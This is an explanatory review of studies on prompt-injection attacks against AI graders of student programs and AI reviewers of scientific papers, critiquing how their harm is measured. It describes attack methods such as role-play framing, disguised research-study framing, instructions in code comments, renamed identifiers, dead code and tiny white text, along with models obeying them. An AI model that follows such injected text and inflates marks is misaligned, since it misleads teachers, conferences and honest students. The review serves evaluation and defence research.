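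Sahoo and colleagues deliberately chose incorrect programs for *How to Trick Your AI TA*, which left a lot of room for inflation. The largest average inflation was 64.8 marks above the true score, for role play on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Marks are capped at 100, so the programs' true scores must have averaged 35.2 or lower. Kay and colleagues' essays had an average human mark of 66.1, so no attack could raise that average by more than 33.9 marks.

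Testing on failing work is reasonable, because students who would otherwise fail have the most to gain from cheating. But the resulting average overstates what would happen if a whole class tried the injection. The last row of the table avoids this problem by dividing the average gain by the average headroom:

share of available marks gained = (mean A − mean C) / (maximum mark − mean C)

Dividing the averages is better than calculating a share for each answer and averaging the shares. An answer that drops only two points, from 98 to 96, has a share of −100%, and the share is undefined for an answer with a clean score of 100.

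The share stays the same from one class to another when an injection moves every mark the same fraction of the way towards full marks. If an injection instead makes the grader eight marks more generous on every piece of work, the average gain is the same in both classes, but the share is 11% for the failing work and 27% for the ordinary class. Studies should report the gain, the share and the average clean score, so that readers can see which figure is stable.

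Headroom also complicates comparisons between graders. Suppose a program deserves 30 out of 100, and one grader gives it a clean score of 30 while a more lenient grader gives it 60. With an injection, both give it 100. The injection effect is 70 for the first grader and 40 for the second, so the lenient grader looks more robust, even though the student gets 70 undeserved marks from each. The true score is therefore a better baseline than the clean score for comparing graders.

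### What an average hides

Three graders can have the same average gain but behave differently. In this invented example, each grades ten answers with and without an injection.

| Grader | Changes in the ten marks | Mean | Median | Marks that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | one rises by 60, nine stay the same | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | all ten rise by 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Z | six rise by 18, four fall by 12 | 6 | 18 | 4 |

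If a student's answer would get 45 without an injection and the pass mark is 50, grader Y would certainly pass it with the injection, giving it 51. If the student's chances match the table, grader X would pass it one time in ten, giving it 105, which the scale caps at 100. Grader Z would pass it six times in ten and otherwise lower its mark to 33.

A worked example in *The Compliance Paradox* has the same weakness. Four submissions gain 10, 60, 20 and 0 marks, an average of 22.5, which Sahoo and colleagues interpret as an average shift of a full letter grade. But one submission accounts for two-thirds of the total gain, and the other three gain only 10 marks on average.

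The simplest remedy is to publish the distribution of the changes, as a histogram or a few percentiles, together with the share of marks that fell. The upper tail should also be reported separately, for example as the 90th percentile and the share of answers that gained a whole grade, because a grader with a small average gain may still give a few students a very large one. Noise also produces some large gains, so these figures need the same regrading or placebo controls as a success rate. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues recommend that institutions monitor the upper tail, but their results table reports only averages and the standard deviations of those averages across attacks, which don't show how much the gains vary between students.

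An average also needs a confidence interval. For N programs whose grade changes have a standard deviation s, the 95% interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N. The previous section's estimates for that table, a standard deviation of about 24 marks and a sample of about 122 programs, give a margin of about 4.3 marks. Of the table's 102 averages for individual models and attacks, 47 are less than 4.3 marks from zero, so nearly half are too small to distinguish from no inflation.

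When each answer has both a clean and an attacked score, the right significance test is a paired test, which uses the difference between the two scores for each answer. Suppose 100 answers gain four marks on average. Scores have a standard deviation of 20 both with and without the injection, and the clean and attacked scores have a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 9 marks, so the average gain has a standard error of 0.9 and is clearly significant. An unpaired test, which treats the clean and attacked scores as unrelated groups, would give a standard error of 2.8 and miss the effect, because it includes the ordinary variation between strong and weak students as noise.

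A few huge jumps can make a t-test unreliable in a small sample. One alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. Kucia and colleagues applied it to grader bias. They also used another alternative, the bootstrap, to calculate confidence intervals. It draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between them. In attack studies, drawing whole questions instead of single answers can be important. Li and colleagues, for example, tested 100 answers to each of 30 questions. If an injection works better on some questions than on others, those 3,000 answers provide less evidence than 3,000 independent answers would.

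### Negative averages

The average change in marks should include losses, where a submission's mark fell, because counting each loss as zero would make noise alone look like inflation. For normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average would be σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so regrading differences with a standard deviation of 10 marks would appear as about four marks of inflation.

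A negative average also helps show whether an injection is worth trying, but only if it is measured from the clean score, because a grader's leniency affects honest work too. The 24-mark shortfall on Llama 3.2 is measured from the true score, so it doesn't by itself show that the injection lowered students' marks. The model may have graded the untouched programs too low as well.

Li and colleagues tested a hand-written injection and a machine-refined one against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four sets of answers, and measured each change from the clean score. The average score fell in six of the eight combinations, and three of those drops, of 5.7% to 7.5% of the scale, were statistically significant. In one case, the injection didn't raise any marks.

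These losses are small next to the possible gains. On the set where the hand-written injection lowered marks by 6.5% of the scale with Claude, it raised them by 83% of the scale with Llama-3.1-8B. If a student knew only that the grader was one of these two, the injection would raise the expected mark if the chance of Llama was above about 7%. The risk of a lower mark from a resistant grader is therefore a weak deterrent, unless the student also risks a penalty if someone finds the injection.

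## How can the harm of an inflated grade be put into a number?

An average gain counts every mark equally, but ten extra marks do more harm when they turn a fail into a pass than when they turn an 85 into a 95. A severity measure is a formula that gives more weight to more harmful errors. Sahoo and colleagues propose one in each of their two papers on AI grading and a third in a paper on AI peer review. Testing specialists have simpler measures, such as the share of failing candidates who pass.

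### Success rate times average gain

In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues define a harmfulness score:

HS = success rate × ΔScore / S_max

The formula multiplies the attack's success rate by ΔScore, the average inflation from the true score, and divides the result by S_max, the maximum mark. Role play on Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 90.98% and an average inflation of 64.81 marks out of 100, so the formula gives 0.9098 × 64.81 / 100 = 0.59. The paper's table lists 5.90 because it uses a scale from 0 to 10.

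According to the paper, the harmfulness score reflects how much a grading error matters in teaching. Giving a correct solution 9 out of 10 is a minor error, while giving a wrong solution a passing mark is a serious one. But the formula doesn't include a pass mark. It only multiplies two figures that the paper already reports, so the score adds no information. Of the 102 harmfulness scores for individual models and attacks, 99 equal that product, allowing for rounding.

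The remaining three appear to be misprints. One involves an attack that prompts the grader to simulate a more permissive AI. On Llama 3.1, this attack had a success rate of 44.26% and an average inflation of +7.56, which gives +0.33, but the table has −0.33. The table's average for this attack across the six models is correct only if the figure is positive. Another score for Llama 3.1 also has the wrong sign (−0.01 instead of 0.01), and one for Llama 3.2 is listed as 0.02, but the product is 0.20.

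A more serious problem is that the formula counts the frequency of success twice. The average inflation already includes the answers on which the attack failed. Suppose the grader is accurate without an injection, and the injection adds g marks (more than 15) to a share p of the answers and nothing to the rest. The average inflation is p × g, so on the 0 to 10 scale

HS = p × (p × g) / 10 = p²g / 10

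If half as many students benefit, and each still gains g marks, the score falls to a quarter.

The score is negative when marks are too low on average. Apart from the misprinted −0.33, the lowest score in the table is −0.23, for an attack that put emojis in programs graded by Gemma 3. Sahoo and colleagues call this "beneficial deflation", but about one in six of those programs still ended up more than 15 marks above its true score. When the average is negative, a higher success rate lowers the score further. With an average of −10, a success rate of 5% gives −0.05 and a success rate of 20% gives −0.20, so the attack that inflates more students' marks looks less harmful.

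### Extra weight for crossing the pass mark

*The Compliance Paradox* has a formula that does include a pass mark. Its pedagogical severity index starts with a severity for each answer:

S = min(100, (A − C) × (1 + 2 × I))

As before, C is the clean score and A is the attacked score. I is 1 if C is below the pass mark of 50 and A is 50 or more, and 0 otherwise. A gain therefore counts three times if it turns a fail into a pass, and no answer can have a severity above 100. The index is the average severity over all answers.

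The paper works through four answers:

| Clean | Attacked | Gain | Crosses 50 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 95 | 10 | no | 10 |
| 30 | 90 | 60 | yes | 100 (180 before the cap) |
| 45 | 65 | 20 | yes | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | no | 0 |
| **Average** | | **22.5** | | **42.5** |

This index adds information because it can't be calculated from the success rate and the average gain. With role play, for example, Qwen3-235B had a higher success rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (89.0% against 83.6%) but a lower severity index (30.4 against 42.9). Qwen's gains must have been smaller or have crossed the pass mark less often, but the index doesn't show which.

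Sahoo and colleagues designed the index to give special weight to "false certification", in which failing work passes. But the formula multiplies the gain, so it gives very little weight to a narrow false pass. A program that rises from 49 to 51 has a severity of 6, while one that rises from 51 to 91 has a severity of 40, even though only the first needed the injection to pass. A fixed penalty would avoid this. If each change from fail to pass added 50 points to the gain, the first program would have a severity of 52 and the second would stay at 40.

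The index also depends on three numbers that somebody has to choose: the multiplier, the pass mark and the cap. The paper sets them without deriving them from evidence about harm. In the four-answer example, changing one at a time has these effects:

| Setting | Severity index |
|---|---|
| As published | 42.5 |
| Gains that cross the pass mark count double, not triple | 37.5 |
| Pass mark of 40 | 32.5 |
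| No cap | 62.5 |

The average gain is 22.5 in every row. With the published settings, any gain of 34 marks or more that crosses the pass mark has a severity of 100, so the index gives the same score to a rise from 16 to 50 and a rise from 16 to 100.

This makes a high index hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B both scored above 48 with role play, and Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean that the two models often gave full marks to programs that don't compile. That may be true, but a grader that raised every program from 34 to 50 would also have an index of 48.

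Noise can raise the index too, because the formula triples a gain that crosses the pass mark but doesn't triple a loss that crosses it. Suppose a program has a clean score of 45, and a second grading without an injection is equally likely to give it 35 or 55. The severity is −10 if the mark is 35 and 30 if it is 55, so the average severity is 10 even though the average change in the mark is zero. The index therefore needs the same regrading or placebo controls as a success rate.

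Finally, the formula treats the clean score, the one given without an injection, as the score the work deserves. Suppose a program deserves 60, and a harsh grader gives it 45 without an injection and 65 with one. The severity is 60 because the formula counts this as a fail turned into a pass, although the work deserved to pass. A lenient grader might give a program that deserves 30 a score of 55 without an injection and 95 with one. The severity is then only 40, with no extra weight for the pass, because the clean score was already a pass, although the work deserved to fail.

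Sahoo and colleagues describe a check that doesn't rely on the grader. A program that doesn't compile can earn only partial credit, so a mark far above that limit must be wrong. But they don't say how many marks the limit is, and their severity formula doesn't use it.

### When the two measures disagree

Suppose 100 answers each deserve 10 marks out of 100, and the grader gives each of them 10 when there is no injection. Attack A adds 20 marks to every answer. Attack B adds 80 marks to 25 of the answers and nothing to the other 75.

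| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate (more than 15 marks gained) | 100% | 25% |
| Harmfulness score (0 to 10) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Severity index (up to 100) | 20 | 25 |
| Failing answers that pass | 0 | 25 |

The harmfulness score rates attack A as four times as harmful as attack B because it counts A's higher success rate twice. The severity index ranks B as worse because all 25 of B's gains cross the pass mark. Without the cap, B's severity index would be 60.

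For a pass/fail course, B is worse, since A leaves every student with a failing mark of 30. If the marks count towards a degree average, A may matter more, because it helps every student who tries it. B doesn't always have the higher severity index either. If the pass mark were 30, A would turn all 100 fails into passes and its index would rise to 60, while B's would stay at 25.

### A severity score for AI peer review

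*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate measure for models that review scientific papers. In the experiments, a model gave each paper up to 5 points on each of seven criteria, for a maximum of 35. A total of 15 or less was a rejection, 16 to 20 was borderline, and 21 or more was an acceptance. Rejections and acceptances each had three bands, such as "weak accept" and "strong accept".

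Their Weighted Adversarial Vulnerability Score (WAVS) combines three parts, each between 0 and 1:

WAVS = 0.2 × score + 0.4 × flip + 0.4 × risk

- The score part is the number of points gained divided by 35. A loss counts as zero.
- The flip part is 0.9 if a rejection becomes an acceptance, or 1 if a strong reject becomes a strong accept. It is 0.4 if the paper moves up into or out of the borderline band, 0.1 if it moves up a band within rejection or acceptance, and 0 otherwise.
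- The risk part is the attacked score divided by 35, multiplied by a weight for the kind of document. The weight is 1 for a conference's blank formatting template, 0.6 for a paper that human reviewers rejected and 0.1 for one that they accepted.

Suppose an injection raises a rejected paper's score from 12 points to 28. The score part is 16/35 = 0.46, the flip part is 0.9 and the risk part is 0.6 × 28/35 = 0.48, so the WAVS is 0.64.

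WAVS improves on the severity index in two ways. It gives a changed decision a fixed weight, so a small gain can count for more than a large one. For example, a rejected paper that rises from 15 to 21 scores 0.54, and one that rises from 21 to 35 scores 0.36. WAVS also takes account of what the document deserves, by using human decisions and templates that contain no research. A template's high grade can't be explained by merit that the human reviewers missed.

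The weakness of the WAVS is that its risk part uses the attacked score without subtracting the clean one. If a lenient model gives a rejected paper 21 points both with and without the injection, the attack has done nothing, but the WAVS is 0.4 × 0.6 × 21/35 = 0.14. If the injection raises a rejected paper's score from 3 points to 8 with a harsh model, the attack has partly worked, but the WAVS is only 0.12. Replacing the attacked score in the risk part with the gain in score would solve this.

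The weights are also a matter of judgement. Sahoo and colleagues rejected equal weights for the three parts because a changed decision matters more to a conference than a slightly higher score. This justifies the order of the weights, but many other sets of weights would have the same order.

The study tested 15 attacks on 13 models. The attack text was in tiny white type on each document's last page. The eight models with downloadable weights reviewed 200 documents: 125 rejected papers, 45 accepted papers and 30 templates. The five proprietary models reviewed 50 documents.

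Some of the downloadable models were extremely vulnerable. An instruction full of deliberate misspellings raised the average score Mistral Small gave by 13.95 points out of 35. An attack that disguised its instructions raised that average by 13.87 points and the share of documents it accepted by 86 percentage points. Qwen3 30B was much more resistant, though the misspelled instruction still raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points.

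None of the attacks changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini. The largest change for a proprietary model was 13 percentage points, or only about six documents, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks did raise GPT-5 Mini's average score by up to 1.84 points, so anyone measuring harm by average score alone would have found some, even though its acceptance rate did not change.

Eleven very different attacks each raised the acceptance rate of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, by exactly 35.35 percentage points. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the model was defaulting to a fixed score instead of responding to each attack's content. If so, harmless added text might have had the same effect, and a placebo control would have shown whether it did.

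In a breakdown of WAVS into its parts, GPT-5 had almost no flips and almost no risk. The low risk partly reflects strict marking. A rejected paper that gets half the available points has a risk of 0.3 even if the injection had no effect, so a model can have a risk near zero only if it gives weak documents very low scores.

### False passes

A false pass is an answer that deserves to fail but receives a passing mark. The false pass rate is the number of false passes divided by the number of answers that deserve to fail. Unlike a severity index, it needs no multiplier or cap, and it is easy to understand. It does require a pass mark and a true score for each answer.

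A second rate divides the same false passes by all the passes. Suppose 80 students in a class of 100 deserve to pass and do. The other 20 all use an injection, and 10 of them pass because of it. The false pass rate is 10/20, or 50%, but 90 students passed in total, so 10/90, or 11%, of the passes are undeserved. The false pass rate shows how well the injection works for a failing student, while the second rate is more useful to an employer, who sees only the students who passed.

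Neither figure shows how many false passes the injection caused, because a lenient grader passes some failing work even without an injection. If 2 of the 20 failing students would have passed anyway, the injection added 8 false passes, or 40 percentage points. In a 2020 experiment with nonsense phrases, Filighera and colleagues reported the false-pass rate both with and without a phrase, which showed that the best phrase added about ten percentage points.

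An AI grader's ordinary errors can be very one-sided. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu built the answers to include some of the claims and omit others, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model credited 10.4% of the missing claims but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Its pass/fail decisions were right for 90% to 96% of the answers, depending on the pass mark, and nearly all of its errors favoured the student.

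Zhu also recommends calculating any statistic about a grader on error-free marks, to see what value a perfect grader would get. Similarly, we can check a severity measure by leaving out the injection and seeing whether the result is zero. The severity index passes this check if regrading produces no noise. WAVS fails because of its risk part. The harmfulness score also fails, because a grader that overmarked every answer by 20 marks would score 2.0 without an attack, the same score as attack A.

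*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also measures whether an injection reduces the criticism in a written review, even if the score stays the same. In teaching, this would capture the harm to a student who gets the same mark but less useful feedback, which no formula based on marks can detect.

### Decision consistency

Testing specialists also measure the consistency of pass/fail decisions. Wolkowitz and Smith's *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* defines decision consistency as the percentage of candidates who would get the same result if they retook the exam, or took an equivalent one, with no memory of the first attempt.

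People can't easily sit an exam twice under those conditions, so researchers usually estimate consistency from a single sitting with a statistical model, as Lee (2005) explains in *Classification Consistency Under the Compound Multinomial Model*. Livingston and Lewis (1993) developed a widely applicable method of this kind in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*. It also estimates how often decisions are accurate, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to judge a grader. When Zhu applied it to marks that contained no errors, it estimated an accuracy of only 75% to 85%. The method treats the questions as a sample of those an examiner might have asked, so it estimates whether someone who passed would also pass with different questions, not whether the grader marked these ones correctly.

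A researcher can measure an AI grader's consistency by having it grade the same work again. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did this with models that review scientific papers. Without any attack, a second run moved 5 of 24 papers across the acceptance threshold with Gemini 3.8 Flash, two upwards and three downwards. It moved 3 of 24 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5. Two GPT models kept every rating the same. If an injection moved two of those 24 papers up to acceptance with Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would have raised no more papers than a second run did.

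Decision consistency is useful as a control, but it doesn't measure harm. A grader that followed every injection and always gave full marks would be unsafe, yet its decision consistency would be 100%.

Human markers are inconsistent too, which limits how precisely anyone can count false passes. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed about 16 million marks from school exams taken in England in 2017. In most cases, they compared an examiner's mark with a "definitive" mark that senior examiners had already given the same answer. A candidate's probability of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one English language and literature qualification.

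These figures are for exact grades, so they don't mean that half of the English candidates might wrongly pass or fail. The probability of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every qualification. Rhead and colleagues also note that some answers have more than one legitimate mark. So when an AI grader gives an essay a narrow pass and a human marker would have given it a narrow fail, the pass may not be false. A rise of several grades is much harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. A study of essays could therefore report all false passes and, separately, those where the true score was well below the pass mark, for example by at least ten marks.

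### Changes in rank order

An inflated grade can also harm other students when a university awards prizes or places to those with the highest marks. Each student who moves up unfairly may push an honest student down the ranking, even though the honest student's mark stays the same.

A common measure of rank order is Spearman's correlation, ρ. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, uses it to check whether a model puts essays in the same order as human markers. If there are no ties,

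ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of students and d is the difference between a student's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means that the order is identical. Like any correlation, ρ misses a uniform rise in marks.

It also changes little when only a few students cheat. Suppose the weakest student in a class uses an injection and comes top. That student moves n − 1 places, and everyone else moves down one, so Σd² = (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1). The formula then simplifies to

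ρ = 1 − 6 / (n + 1)

If an injection moves the worst answer in a class of 100 to first place, all 99 honest students lose a place, but Spearman's ρ between the old and new rankings is still 0.94. Other measures of overall agreement have the same weakness, including quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a grader's marks with human marks and allows for chance agreement. Testing organizations generally accept a kappa above 0.70, and a single badly wrong mark in a large class would rarely bring a good grader below that.

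Counting the people who lose something is more informative. If a university gives a prize to the top ten students, a researcher can count how many of the ten who deserve it no longer receive it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) made a similar count for a machine learning conference that accepts about 30% of submissions. In a simulation, they replaced 5% of the human reviews with AI reviews of papers that contained hidden instructions. About 12% of the papers originally in the top 30% dropped out of it, which is roughly 3.6% of all the papers. Replacing human reviews with AI reviews of unaltered papers also changed the rankings, though by less, so the hidden instructions caused only part of the 12%.

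## How far have injections inflated grades for programming work?

In two large studies of AI graders for code, role-play injections raised marks by tens of points out of 100 on most of the models tested. In the first study, most other types of injection barely changed the average mark. The graders in both studies read the programs but could not run them, so they could not check in the usual way whether the programs worked.

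### Seventeen attacks on incorrect programs

For *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues collected about 25,000 student programs from four academic sources. Each program came with a problem description, a rubric and a human grade. They chose incorrect solutions. They adapted more than 20 attacks from research on jailbreaking and reported results for 17 of them on six models: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. Each model gave the programs a mark out of 100 under the rubric's five headings.

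Only role play (88% success, 51 marks above the true score) and disguised intent (47%, 19 marks) clearly worked on average. With 12 of the other 15 attacks, the average mark was within four points of the true score.

The paper prints an example of each attack, and three of them include nearly the same sentence, with a claim that the code is correct and an order to give it full marks. One uses the sentence without any framing. The disguised-intent example presents it as part of a research study, and the role-play example presents it as a rule that a fictional lenient teacher follows. Comparing the three types therefore gives an idea of how much the framing matters. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of marks above or below the true score.

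| Grader | Order alone | Research study | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0%, −4.1 | 81.1%, +56.4 | 91.0%, +64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.1%, −3.5 | 96.7%, +56.6 | 97.5%, +55.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.5%, −2.9 | 34.2%, +3.1 | 96.7%, +58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.1%, −4.6 | 38.5%, +3.3 | 94.3%, +43.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 51.6%, +9.8 | 13.1%, −11.4 | 91.0%, +35.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.6%, +9.2 | 21.2%, +3.4 | 58.2%, +47.5 |
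| **Average** | **25.0%, +0.6** | **47.5%, +18.6** | **88.1%, +50.9** |

The research-study framing raised marks by about 60 with the two proprietary models, Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini. With the other four, it made little difference or lowered the marks, so its average effect of 19 marks is not typical of any of the six models. Role play worked on all six.

Role play succeeded least often on Gemma, which Sahoo and colleagues call the most resilient model, but Gemma's marks still ended up 47.5 points too high on average, more than those of either Llama model. An attempt counts as unsuccessful if the mark is at most 15 points above the true score, so the successful attempts on Gemma must have averaged at least 71 points above it.

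A model's average over all 17 attacks is also a poor guide to its safety, because a student needs only one attack that works. GPT-4.1 Mini had the second-lowest average success rate, 26.9%, because most attacks failed on it, but two worked about 97% of the time.

Personas also change marks when the teacher writes them into the grading instructions. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) varied the persona for two computer science exams, without any injection. On an exam with about 65 marks, a lenient persona raised GPT-5.4's average error from 4.3 to 8.3 marks, nearly all of it in the students' favour. On the other exam, with 35 marks, a harsh persona raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.4 to 4.4 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2.

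Habibullah and colleagues tested the parts of the harsh persona separately and found that the description of the teacher's character had little effect. Most of the damage came from two rules about withholding credit that accompanied it. This seems to conflict with the table above, where an order for full marks did little unless it was framed with a persona or a research study. The reason may be that a rule in the teacher's instructions already has the teacher's authority, while a rule in a student's comment needs a frame that makes it look like part of the grading setup. That would fit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models infer who is speaking from the style of a passage. Neither grading study tested this explanation.

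### How many programs the results cover

The success rates in *How to Trick Your AI TA* probably come from about 122 programs for each model and attack, not 25,000. Of the 102 rates, 98 are whole multiples of 1/122, rounded to two decimal places as percentages. For example, 90.98% is 111/122 and 97.54% is 119/122. Only about 1% of percentages with two decimal places fit this pattern, so the match can't be a coincidence. The other four rates may be misprints, or some of the model's replies may have been unusable.

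With 122 programs, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a success rate near 50% and 6 points for one near 88%. With 25,000 programs, it would be below 1 point. The role-play result holds at either sample size, but the margin reflects only which programs were sampled. A different wording of the same attack might do much better or worse, and testing more programs would not reveal this.

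The paper's text and table give different averages for two models. Llama 3.1's average success rate is 65.8% in the text and 40.4% in the table. Gemma's average inflation is 3.43 marks in the text and 4.26 in the table. The table is more reliable because its figures match the averages of each model's 17 individual results. The text's figure for Gemma may have come from the wrong row, since 3.43 is also Gemma's result for disguised intent.

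### Nine models and four languages

In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues tested nine models on C, C++, Java and Python programs that averaged 45 to 50 lines. They used 650 programs for the high-capacity models and 2,500 for the lighter ones, with margins of error of at most 3.8 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. They counted an injection as successful if it raised the grade by more than 15 marks over the clean score, which experts had checked (r = 0.92).

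The table shows the success rate of role play in each language. The last column shows the average over all attacks, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Grader | C | C++ | Java | Python | Average | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 97.8% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.5% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 97.8% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 92.2% | 43.5% |
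| Qwen3-235B | 87.6% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 96.7% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 83.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.5% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 82.2% | 77.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 91.0% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 71.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% | 25.6% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.5% | 33.3% | 34.4% | 23.0% | 29.5% | 25.4% |

GPT-5 has no figure in the last column because Sahoo and colleagues report a difference of exactly zero between role play and the average attack in every language. This suggests that they tested GPT-5 only with role play, so its resistance to the other attacks is unknown.

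The results table gives a severity index instead of average gains. The formula for the index multiplies a gain by between one and three, so DeepSeek's index of 51.0 means that role play added at most 51 marks on average. It probably added at least 17, since very few of the marks can have fallen.

By the same reasoning, role play raised the marks GPT-OSS 120B gave by at most 1.6 on average, so it caused almost no inflation despite a success rate of 32.4%. As with GPT-5 Mini, gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out. Normally distributed noise would need a standard deviation of about 33 marks to produce these changes, which is a lot for a grader at temperature zero, so the injection may have raised some marks and lowered others.

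An answer can gain more than 15 marks only if its clean score is below 85. With Llama 3.1 8B, 97.1% of the programs gained that much, so nearly all of them had clean scores below that. The results therefore describe programs that the graders marked down even without an injection, and the success rate would be lower in a class with many good programs.

Role play succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash at similar rates in both studies, 91% in the first and 84% in the second. The size of the inflation differed more, with marks averaging 65 points above the true score in the first study but at most 43 above the clean score in the second. Gemini's leniency could explain some of the difference, as could a sample of better programs, whose marks had less room to rise. Both studies also included GPT-OSS and Gemma, but in different sizes. Role play worked much less well on the larger GPT-OSS model and much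 better on the larger Gemma, so size alone is a poor predictor of whether role play will succeed.

Sahoo and colleagues point out that role play succeeded against GPT-5 91% of the time for C++ and 62% for Python. They attribute the gap to C++'s long comments and headers, which they think help to mask an injection. But Java, which marks comments in the same way as C++, had the lowest success rate against GPT-5, 60%. C++ also had the highest rate for only four of the nine models. The programs may differ in more than language. One of the four source collections consists of Python and Bash programs, so the Python work probably came partly from different courses, with different tasks and different clean scores.

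### Text that doesn't change the program

A compiler discards comments and treats names as arbitrary symbols, so either can contain an instruction without changing what the program does. *The Compliance Paradox* also places injections in code that the model reads but the computer never runs, such as a branch whose condition is always false.

Renaming is safe only if the student replaces every occurrence of a name, no two items get the same name, and nothing outside the program uses the old names. Many automatic tests call a student's function by the name the assignment specifies, so they would fail if the student renamed it. Comments and unused code don't have this problem.

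The study can't show which of the three places is most effective, because each type of attack appeared in only one of them. Role play, for instance, was always in a comment. Sahoo and colleagues found renaming less effective against the larger models, but the renaming attacks also differed from the others in content, such as emojis and ciphers.

A code comment can change an AI grader's verdict even if it contains no instructions. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all the comments. They then added a two-word comment declaring the code correct. The share of wrong Python programs that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 36.9% to 49.0%. It rose from 19.3% to 34.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16.5% to 41.9% with Llama 3.1 70B.

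Changes with no message sometimes had effects just as large. When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48.2% of the wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%. This matches the effect of the comment on the same model. Adding six functions that the program never used raised the figure to 55.1%. But a comment that misdescribed the task made the models reject more programs, including correct ones.

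These results support using placebo controls in studies of code. If random names make a grader more generous, a researcher who hides an instruction in the names should compare the result with random names of the same length, not with the original program. Instructions hidden in unused code need a similar control. Without these controls, some of the measured injection effect may come from the unfamiliar names or the extra length. That could explain a gain of a few marks, but not role play's 51.

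### When tests set part of the mark

In both of Sahoo and colleagues' studies, the rubric awards 60 of the 100 marks for correct results, which tests could measure. If a teacher let tests decide those 60 marks, an injection could affect only the other 40, which are for format and efficiency. In the first study, role play left Gemini's marks 65 points too high on average, which is more than the 40 points an injection could add under this arrangement.

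If tests carried 60 of the 100 marks, a program that failed every test would get at most 40, which is below the pass mark of 50 used in *The Compliance Paradox*. But a program that earned only 10 of the test marks could still pass if an injection secured all 40 of the others.

How well tests protect against injections depends on what the teacher uses the model for. Some courses use a model to decide how much partial credit a nearly correct program deserves when it fails its tests. The model's judgement then replaces the test result, so an injection can affect all the marks available for partial credit.

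Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate a grader that combines a model with tests. They consider their findings most relevant to written feedback and to partial credit for programs that don't compile. They suggest that a compilation check might stop some injections before the model reads them. Such a check shouldn't stop many of their own injections, because their rules required the altered programs to compile.

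Asking a model to think about tests is not a good substitute for running them. Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases and judge each program against them. With this prompt, the comment declaring the code correct increased the model's acceptance rate for wrong Python programs by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7. But the model also accepted fewer correct programs, 63.8% instead of 79.7%.

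A model can also check things that tests miss. *Beyond Simple Input-Output Assessment Tasks* (2026) describes SAGE, a model-based check that runs independently of a course's automated test platform. Tests that compare outputs can't always show whether a student used the required method. In an exercise on pointers, for example, a student may get the right output another way. SAGE scores the code against the exercise's instructions, and the score helps the instructor decide which programs to inspect.

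An injection against a system like this would make an inspection less likely. It wouldn't add marks directly, because the model only advises the instructor. A researcher could measure the harm by comparing how many rule-breaking programs go uninspected with and without the injection.

### A grader for notebooks

The grader in *Beyond Unit Tests* marks Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, results, graphs and written analysis in one file. It was used in a machine learning course with 24 students. To test injections, the researchers wrote a weak answer to each of three questions and six altered versions of each answer, making 21 notebooks. The injections included an order to override the instructions, a false message that grading was complete, a fake note from a grader, hidden characters and a self-assessment that copied the rubric. The grader's defences were active throughout.

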